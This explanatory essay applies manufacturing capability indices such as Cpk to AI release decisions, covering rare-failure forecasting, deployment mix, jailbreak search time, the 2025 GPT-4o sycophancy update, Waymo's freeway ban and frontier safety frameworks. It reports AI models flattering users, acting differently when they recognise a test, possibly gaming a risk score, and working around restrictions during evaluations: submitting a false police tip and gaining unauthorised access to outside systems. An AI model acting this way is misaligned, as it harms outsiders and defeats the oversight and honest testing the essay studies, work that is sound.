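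Most measurements of AI systems have a maximum, such as a cap on reply length, so their variance is finite, but a few results at the maximum can account for most of it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of models' replies to random strings of 40 tokens (words or parts of words). About half the replies from OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, had fewer than 70 tokens. An estimated 0.385% reached the 20,000-token cap.

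Suppose a developer sets the upper limit at 20,000 tokens, and the other replies average 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 200. Including the runaway replies, the mean is about 226 and the standard deviation about 1,245, so:

Cpk = (20,000 − 226) / (3 × 1,245) = 5.3

A normal process with that index would practically never fail, but this one fails once in 260 replies, which gives an equivalent Cpk of only 0.89. A sample of 200 replies would have a 46% chance of containing no runaway reply, and the calculated index would then be around 33.

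### Percentiles and transformations

In 1989 John Clements proposed replacing the mean and standard deviation with percentiles, and ISO's 22514 standards on capability also use this approach. For a characteristic with only an upper limit, Jiang and Yang give the index as:

Percentile index = (USL − P50) / (P99.865 − P50)

P50 is the median, and P99.865 is the value that 99.865% of results fall below. In a normal distribution, these are the mean and the point three standard deviations above it, so the index equals Cpk. Whatever the distribution's shape, an index of 1.0 means 0.135% of results fall beyond the limit.

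That guarantee holds only at 1.0. For the t process, a percentile index of 4/3 allows about 580 failures per million, compared with 32 for a normal process, and an index of 5/3 allows about 300, compared with 0.29. These rates are lower than those for Cpk, but the rate at 5/3 is still about 1,000 times what an engineer used to normal data would expect.

The percentile is also hard to estimate, because only one result in 741 lies beyond it. A sample needs about 2,200 results to have a 95% chance of containing at least one such result, and an equivalent Cpk of 1.0 requires the same number of failure-free tests. In a sample of that size, the estimate depends on roughly the third-highest result. Even with 10,000 results from the t process, the estimate of an index whose true value is 1.0 could range from about 0.8 to 1.2.

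If an engineer takes the percentile directly from the data, the index reaches 1.0 when no more than 0.135% of the results exceed the limit. A gate at 1.0 is then equivalent to counting failures, so the measurements offer no advantage over pass/fail results.

With fewer results, engineers fit a curve to the data and read the percentile from it. Clements chose the curve using the sample's skewness and tail weight. Jiang and Yang compare candidates such as the Weibull, gamma and log-normal distributions with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They warn that the curve with the best score may still fit badly, and that passing a statistical test doesn't prove a curve is right. Most of the data are in the middle of the distribution, so two curves can fit almost equally well but give very different percentiles.

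The workflow begins with a search for outliers that could distort the analysis. This makes sense when an outlier comes from a misread gauge, but in the OLMo example, removing the outliers would remove every failure.

Another option is to transform the data so that they look normal. The Box-Cox method replaces each positive value x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with log x when λ is 0. The engineer chooses the λ that brings the data closest to normal, transforms the limit in the same way, and calculates an ordinary Cpk. This can work well for response times, whose logarithms are often close to normal. Box-Cox mainly corrects skewness, so it does little for symmetrical heavy tails such as those of the t distribution. Johnson's family of transformations is more flexible. Jiang and Yang object that transformed data are confusing to interpret, and would rather fit a distribution that makes sense for the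 process. Transforming the data and fitting a distribution both still require extrapolating beyond the largest measurement.

### Inputs with very different risks

For pass/fail results, the equivalent Cpk is calculated directly from the failure rate, so it doesn't depend on choosing the right distribution curve. People still describe AI failures as heavy-tailed, and they can mean three things: that the chance of failure varies enormously between inputs, that there are very many rare kinds of failure, or that a few failures cause most of the harm. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, if a chatbot's only failure is that it always gives the wrong time for one obscure bus route, its chance of failure varies enormously between inputs, but it has only one kind of failure and causes little harm.

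The evidence is best for differences between inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

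A model graded these answers, and there were so many that even rare grading mistakes matter. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of requests look unsafe even if every answer were harmless. The lower figures for Phi-4 (27%) and Olmo-3-7B (18%) suggest that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for those models, but some of the increase may still come from grading mistakes.

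Small changes in wording also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of nearly every request, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A test that used only the original wording would have missed this risk. A typical paraphrase may have less effect than the worst of 25, and none of the five models tested used the long reasoning that is now common.

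Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found similar variation by looking at repeated attempts. If an attack on a model works with probability p each time, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially with k. Earlier studies had found that the average of this chance over many prompts falls much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this happens only if enough prompts have a p very close to zero.

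For example, if every prompt has a 1% chance of being broken on each attempt, about four prompts in 100,000 remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts each. If that chance is instead spread evenly between 0 and 2% across prompts, the average is still 1%, but about 5% of prompts remain unbroken.

The pattern appeared in mathematics problems and in attacks on several leading models of the time, but not in attacks on Llama 3 8B. Attackers broke through that model on every prompt they tried, so there was no group of prompts that it almost always resisted. The result also concerns prompts where the model hardly ever misbehaves, while the inputs where it misbehaves most often matter more for a release decision.

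### Forecasting the worst inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how risky the worst inputs will be when a model handles far more queries than its developers tested. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The method has six steps:

1. Collect a set of evaluation queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
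2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives a usable number even if no reply has shown it yet.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores, and pair each with the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
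6. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

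Suppose the line puts the cutoff for the riskiest 1% of queries at a p of 0.01%, and the cutoff for the riskiest 0.1% at 0.1%. Between those cutoffs, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. It falls by another quarter each time the queries become ten times rarer, so at 1 in 100,000 it is 3.89, or a p of about 2%. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about once in 50 replies.

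Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They also tested how different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) affected choices such as whether to accept a shutdown. For comparison, they made forecasts from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, assuming a normal curve, much as Cpk does. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

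| Forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p of any query, dangerous information | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries with p above a set level, dangerous information | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad reply, dangerous information | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Highest p of any system prompt, misaligned choices | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
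| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 12,600-fold |

The extreme value method is much more accurate where the normal curve fails badly, but some of its errors are still large. A sixfold error in either direction around a failure rate of 0.135% gives equivalent Cpk values from 0.80 to 1.17. For the highest p in the first row, Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

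For a release gate, underestimates are worse than overestimates. In the tests on dangerous information, the extreme value method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve. Larger evaluation sets reduced the typical error for the highest p from about 100-fold with 100 queries to about 20-fold with 1,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular statement about how to make chlorine gas, because a computer can calculate it without generating replies. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full replies and checked them for a key word. In that test, the typical error for the highest p was only about 1.5-fold. When the highest p was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this three times in four.

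Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking larger extrapolations would have been too expensive. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which often stops being true after release.

### Many rare kinds of failure

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that self-driving cars face a heavy tail of unusual events. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen describe this tail as a very large number of hazards that each occur very rarely, and argue that developers cannot ignore the risk that remains after deployment. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that such a tail could defeat the approach of driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on.

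Suppose a car has ten kinds of fault, each causing a failure once in 100,000 miles, so that it fails once in 10,000 miles overall. A test of 10 million miles would almost certainly reveal all ten, and the engineers could fix them. Now suppose the car has 10,000 kinds of fault, each causing a failure once in 100 million miles. The overall failure rate is the same, but the test would reveal only about 950 kinds. Even if the engineers fixed all of these, about 90% of the original failure rate would remain.

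The two cars would have the same equivalent Cpk before the test. The index doesn't show how much the next round of fixes will achieve.

This is a good argument, but it depends on how many rare hazards there are, and there is little evidence on that. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the conditions a car meets as long-tailed but only "potentially" heavy-tailed, and adds that a rare case isn't necessarily a difficult one. The safety standard ISO 21448 nevertheless requires developers to determine how much rare cases add to the remaining risk, even though nobody can list them all in advance.

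The evidence for language models is less direct. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

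They trace the error to three sources. Random noise in the ten highest scores usually pushes the forecast up, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than not. If the true tail is curved, the straight line can be too high or too low. And if the evaluation set contains no examples of a rare, risky kind of input, the forecast will be too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment around the last problem, using a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a set of 44 evaluation prompts would contain none about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one about 94% of the time. The experiment shows that rare kinds of input can ruin a forecast, but because it was designed to include them, it doesn't show how common they are in real use. Curvature could also explain some of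 the error on the toxic prompts.

Some evidence points the other way. Kim and colleagues found that a few values caused most of the errors in their school mathematics problems, and developers can fix a fault like that once they know about it.

Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment, but only about threefold on the toxic prompts, where they used a version that changed the model as little as possible. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

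Other methods search for rare failures instead of extrapolating. Eshra and colleagues repeatedly kept the 10% of prompts with the longest replies, generated similar prompts, and multiplied the proportions together. With 3,700 runs, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort would reach 20,000 tokens on 0.034% of their random prompts. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, they estimated 1.3%. The method agreed well with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but they don't claim it is accurate for much rarer events.

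The estimates also depended heavily on which generator produced the prompts. Nemotron-Nano-9B reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts from one generator and 0.93% from another. Those rates are equivalent to Cpk values of −0.04 and 0.78.

For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimation methods on very small models, using outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero, while others tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised. An estimate of zero is the worst possible mistake for a release gate because it converts to an infinite equivalent Cpk.

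### A few failures that do most of the harm

A failure rate counts every failure equally. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares severe car crashes to winning a lottery in reverse. A sample of lottery tickets would probably include plenty of small prizes but no jackpot, the prize that matters most. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile, so a data set can easily contain none.

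Suppose two AI systems each handle a million requests and fail 1,350 times, which gives both an equivalent Cpk of 1.0. Each of system A's failures costs somebody $10. System B's failures also cost $10 each, except for one that costs $1 million.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million requests | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Equivalent Cpk | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cost of failures per million requests | $13,500 | $1,013,490 |
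| Average cost of a failure | $10 | about $751 |

System B does 75 times as much harm, but a test is unlikely to reveal the difference. A run of 2,200 requests has only a 0.2% chance of including a million-dollar failure. Even if an engineer collected 100 of system B's failures and worked out the cost of each, there would be about a 93% chance that all of them cost $10. A test would need about 3 million requests to have a 95% chance of including a million-dollar failure.

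The average can be even less stable than this. If failures above any given level of harm are always ten times as common as failures above ten times that level, each tenfold range of harm adds the same amount to the expected harm. Without an upper limit on harm, the expected harm is infinite, and the sample average tends to keep rising as more data come in.

It is hard to say whether harm from AI systems follows such a pattern. The OLMo figures show that computing costs can be very concentrated. Under the assumptions used earlier, 0.385% of replies would produce about a third of all tokens. But long replies waste money and time and rarely injure anyone. The random prompts are also unlike what people normally type, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures don't estimate how often such replies occur in real use.

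Safety tests show little about the severity of harm because of how they score answers. Angell and colleagues used a grader that gives each answer to a harmful request one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or above as harmful. Because the scale stops at 1, it can't record one answer as a thousand times worse than another, so these scores wouldn't show a heavy tail of harm even if one existed.

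A developer could instead base the gate on expected harm, by multiplying the rate of each type of failure by its cost and adding up the results. Someone would then have to put a price on injuries, lost privacy and bad advice, and the total would depend mostly on the rarest failures, whose estimates are the least certain. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity avoids this pricing, but each limit needs its own evidence. To show that system B's million-dollar failure happens less than once in 10 million requests, the developer would need about 30 million tests in which it never occurred.

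## Does a pass in staged testing hold after deployment?

A capability index predicts future output only if the process is stable and the engineer has sampled it under the conditions in which it will run. In the tool-wear example, the inspector violated the second requirement by measuring parts only when the cutting tool was fresh. An AI system can fail both requirements without any change to the model, because its failure rate depends on the deployment context (the users, tasks, tools and surroundings it operates with after release).

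### One chatbot, two kinds of question

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to 0.02% of questions about orders and to 2% of questions about drug interactions. Questions about drug interactions make up 5% of the release test but half of the questions after release.

Failure rate in testing = 0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.119%

Failure rate in use = 0.5 × 0.02% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.01%

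The chatbot's equivalent Cpk is about 1.01 in testing and 0.77 in use. It passes a release threshold of 1.0 but fails 8.5 times as often in use as in testing, although it answers each kind of question equally well in both.

| Share of questions about drugs | Failures per million questions | Equivalent Cpk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1.18 |
| 5% | 1,190 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 2,180 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 4,160 | 0.88 |
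| 50% | 10,100 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 0.68 |

The index drops below 1.0 once drug questions exceed about 5.8% of the total, so the pharmacy had almost no room for error in predicting how often people would ask them.

The gap between 1.01 and 0.77 resembles the gap between Cpk and Ppk, because the higher figure in each pair leaves out variation that customers will experience. But engineers could calculate both Cpk and Ppk for the output shaft from one sample, because it covered 25 batches. The pharmacy can't calculate 0.77 from its test results alone, because it also needs to know how many of the real questions will be about drugs, and it may not find out until after the launch.

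### Testing each context separately

If the pharmacy reports the two contexts separately, it gets a Cpk of 1.18 for order questions and 0.68 for drug questions. If each must reach 1.0, the chatbot fails on drug questions whatever the mix. The pharmacy could then release it for orders only and send drug questions to a pharmacist. It could also combine the two rates in other proportions, as in the table, to see how much a change in use would matter.

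Finding a context this weak takes few questions. At a failure rate of 2%, about 150 questions give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Sorting the pooled test's failures by topic would also give a strong clue, because about five in six would come from the small share of questions about drugs.

Showing that every context is good takes far more tests. The 2,200 failure-free tests needed for an equivalent Cpk of 1.0 apply to each context, so ten contexts need 22,000. Requiring zero failures would also reject nearly every good system. The larger plan described earlier would take 144,000 tests across the ten contexts, and a system with an 80% chance of passing in each context would still have only about an 11% chance of passing in all ten.

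Someone also has to decide what counts as a separate context. A car-parts supplier that studies each cavity of a mould can count the cavities. An AI developer could divide use by task, language, type of user or available tools, and ten tasks in ten languages make 100 combinations. A context that nobody thinks of gets no tests of its own, and reweighting the results can't make up for that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

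OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that did well in testing but lasted only a few days in use. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

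Before the launch, OpenAI put the update through automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on testing by experts and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update on the basis of the evaluations and the A/B test despite the experts' unease.

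OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Unlike in the pharmacy case, the mix of inputs was probably not the main problem here, because the A/B test used real users asking their own questions. A larger trial of the same kind might well have given the same result. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Thumbs-up ratings had also become part of the training, so the test shared a bias with the process it was supposed to check. A capability index based on user approval would probably have passed the update too.

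The trial was also a poor guide to longer use. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier post in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased someone at the time, but not whether it encouraged a bad decision a month later.

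OpenAI says people had also started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common even a year earlier and that the company had not made a primary focus. Flattery that is a nuisance in a reply about a spreadsheet can be dangerous in a reply to someone in distress.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality, among others, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signs, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to add a trial phase with volunteer users in some cases.

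These changes move away from a single-number gate. Albertini and colleagues valued their SCFC index partly because it removes an engineer's "feeling" from the decision, but in this case feeling was the only check that came close to catching the fault. Such unease is a reason to investigate before launch, but not to let any tester veto any release, since one case can't show how often it is a false alarm.

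The episode also shows how briefly a pass may apply. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it concluded that no launch is really "small". Prestolite can require a new submission when a supplier changes its tooling or materials. At that rate of updates, an AI developer with a similar rule would have to repeat its approval of a single model every two or three months.

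### Waymo's average and its freeway problem

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a good safety record in real use. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers (reported in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. These reductions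 are relative to human drivers, so the differences between cities could come from the human drivers as well as from the robotaxis.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the order cited two events. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them but continued service on ordinary streets.

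Waymo already knew that its cars were entering closed freeway work zones. It had paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such entries. It resumed service later in the year, but the DMV found that the earlier corrections had not stopped the problem. Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and calls the events largely isolated.

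A system can have a good average and still perform badly in one context. Suppose one mile in 1,000 runs through freeway roadworks, and the cars crash ten times as often there as elsewhere. That would raise their overall crash rate by only 0.9%, and an 82% reduction would still round to 82%. Incidents without a collision don't affect the crash rate, so they would appear only in a separate measure, such as the share of closed work zones that the cars enter. Calculating that share requires the number of work zones the cars handled correctly as well as the number they entered.

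The DMV in effect set a separate requirement for the conditions where Waymo is weak. Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. There is a case for judging Waymo by its average safety instead, because passengers who can't take a driverless car on the freeway will often travel with a human driver, which may be more dangerous. But the risk in a closed lane falls mostly on road workers, and fewer crashes on the streets of Phoenix do little to protect them.

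### Models that recognise a test

Factory staff may take extra care during an approval run, but steel behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. An AI model can sometimes infer from its input that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In testing before release, a recent model often considered that it might be in an evaluation.

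Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change the result. A release gate is affected by how much the failure rate differs between inputs that the model takes for tests and inputs that it takes for real use. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and never fails the ones it recognises, but behaves in the rest as it would after release. Its true failure rate is then twice the measured one, and a measured equivalent Cpk of 1.0 corresponds to a true value of 0.93. If it recognises 95% of its tests, the true failure rate is 20 times the measured one, and the true Cpk is 0.64. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the measured rate but wouldn't correct this bias.

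Developers have begun to measure whether models recognise tests, but there is less evidence about how this recognition affects behaviour. Anthropic reported that the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

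A model might be more careful in a test than in deployment, or less careful because it assumes that nothing in the test has real consequences. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists two related limits on its safety case: awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes, and there may be harmful behaviour that occurs only in particular contexts and is harder to find than the company expects.

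### Users who look for failures

The equivalent Cpk is based on the assumption that failures are accidents that occur at a certain rate among ordinary inputs. Some users of an AI system deliberately search for inputs that get past its safeguards, and once they find one, they can reuse it and share it.

Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, and one ordinary request in a million gets a dangerous answer. The service then has 1,000 failures a day and an equivalent Cpk of about 1.58. If somebody publishes a prompt that always gets a dangerous answer, and people send it 10,000 times a day, failures rise to 11,000 a day. The index only falls to about 1.41, which many car manufacturers would still accept. The average harm per failure probably rises too, because the additional dangerous answers go to people who sought them out.

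Testers can instead measure how much effort it takes to get past a system's safeguards. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, says that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. But the time its experts needed to find a general method of bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. A failure rate on ordinary questions would have shown neither the remaining weakness nor the improvement.

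Search time is a limited release criterion because it depends on who is searching and with what tools, and because several hours is not long if one person's success can be shared with everyone the same day. It is still more relevant to deliberate misuse than the failure rate on a fixed set of questions. A developer therefore needs a separate requirement for misuse and must expect attackers to learn new methods after release.

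### Tests that reached real websites

A factory can scrap the bad parts from a trial run before anybody uses them, but a test of an AI agent can affect outsiders if the agent has access to real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a fee or access-token requirement for data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

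Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one such case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying that it might have information about an unsolved killing. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

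Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

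Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them took action against real people. It resumed most of its evaluations after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

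These precautions are sensible but can make a test less like real use. If an agent will browse the live web after release, a test without live websites leaves out part of its deployment context. An imitation website may also be easier to recognise as a test. Anthropic found that most of the behaviours in its October report were forms of what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. A simplified test environment with few restrictions would give a model few chances to do this.

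Staged testing needs conditions for entering the riskier stages as well as for release. A company that sets conditions only for release has no rule to prevent harm during the tests.

### Limited release and gradual rollout

A limited release is the closest equivalent to a factory's pilot run. The developer gives a system to a small share of its users, or allows it in only some contexts. In a gradual rollout, the developer then widens access in steps. Waymo, for example, had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). When the problem with work zones recurred, the company could withdraw the freeway service and keep operating on streets.

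A limited release has two advantages over a laboratory test. The inputs come from real users, so the developer doesn't have to guess the mix, and there are many more of them. If a service handles a billion requests a day, 1% of its traffic is 10 million requests a day, 100 times the number that Kaur treats as a practical ceiling for testing. At that volume, a failure that occurs independently with a probability of one in 10 million per request has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once within three days.

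A limited release exposes a failure only if somebody notices it. In the shaft study, an inspector measured the parts, but nobody checks most of a chatbot's replies, and a user who gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out. A limited release can reveal crashes, slow responses and obvious nonsense within hours, but it is much less likely to reveal errors that look right or harm that takes months to appear.

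Counting requests can also overstate the evidence. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and the correlation between results for the same user is 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 100,000 requests count for about as much as 2,000 independent ones. That would be too few to support an equivalent Cpk of 1.0, even with no failures. Adding new users would help more than collecting more requests from the same ones.

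Whether a pass holds also depends on which users are in the trial. A random sample resembles the wider public at the time of the trial. Volunteers, such as those in OpenAI's planned opt-in phase, may give more detailed feedback, but they are probably keener and more experienced than the average user. A small trial may also attract few attackers, especially if the developer invites only customers it trusts. Whoever takes part, a trial in June can't cover events that happen only in winter.

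Even a perfect sample leaves some uncertainty, because people change how they use a product once they know what it can do. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives good answers about orders, customers may start to trust it with questions about drugs. The release then changes the mix of inputs, and the trial covers only how customers used the chatbot before that change.

A slower rollout exposes fewer people to a fault. A fault that reaches 1% of users for four days causes about a twenty-fifth of the exposure of one that reaches everyone for a day. But the developer must look for the right fault while access is still limited. Keeping the GPT-4o update to a small share of users for longer would have helped only if OpenAI had also been checking for sycophancy, or had treated its experts' unease as a reason to wait.

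## What numerical release criteria do AI developers and regulators use?

Some of the conditions that developers and regulators set for releasing AI systems contain numbers. Most of these numbers describe how capable a model is, how large a training run must be before a rule applies, or how long a company must wait. Few set a limit on a measured failure rate, as a minimum Cpk does.

### Frontier safety frameworks

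The largest developers publish frontier safety frameworks for their most capable models. Each framework describes capabilities that pose severe risks and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

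| Framework | A threshold in words | A threshold with a number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | AI progress doubles, probably because AI is doing the research |
| OpenAI | The model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
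| Google DeepMind | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates because of the model | None for the same capability |

Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the earlier rate. For example, if a year's progress used to be equivalent to a ninefold increase in training resources, it would now have to be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. A model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

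These numbers measure power or speed, not reliability. Reaching one means the company should take more precautions, much as a factory fits stronger guards to a more powerful press. It doesn't mean the model has failed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. In November, the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). By the end of that month, Anthropic had said that it met its threshold, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

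A factory with a threshold of 2.0 would have to decide whether "nearly twice" was a pass and how much error the estimate contained. Anthropic's policy sets no confidence level for this. It counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so the company can act early, but it also makes the judgment itself. Google DeepMind's framework has something closer to a guard band. Its early-warning tests have an alert level below the dangerous capability, so that a model should not cross the actual threshold before the next round of testing.

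Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't block a release either. The company plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, strengthen its security research, and have outsiders review its risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under its original, stricter policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

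For most decisions, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on other companies' models being just as risky. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that people may interpret its requirement for a "strong argument" differently, but says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests would determine whether an argument is strong.

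### From a 3.1% rate to a low risk

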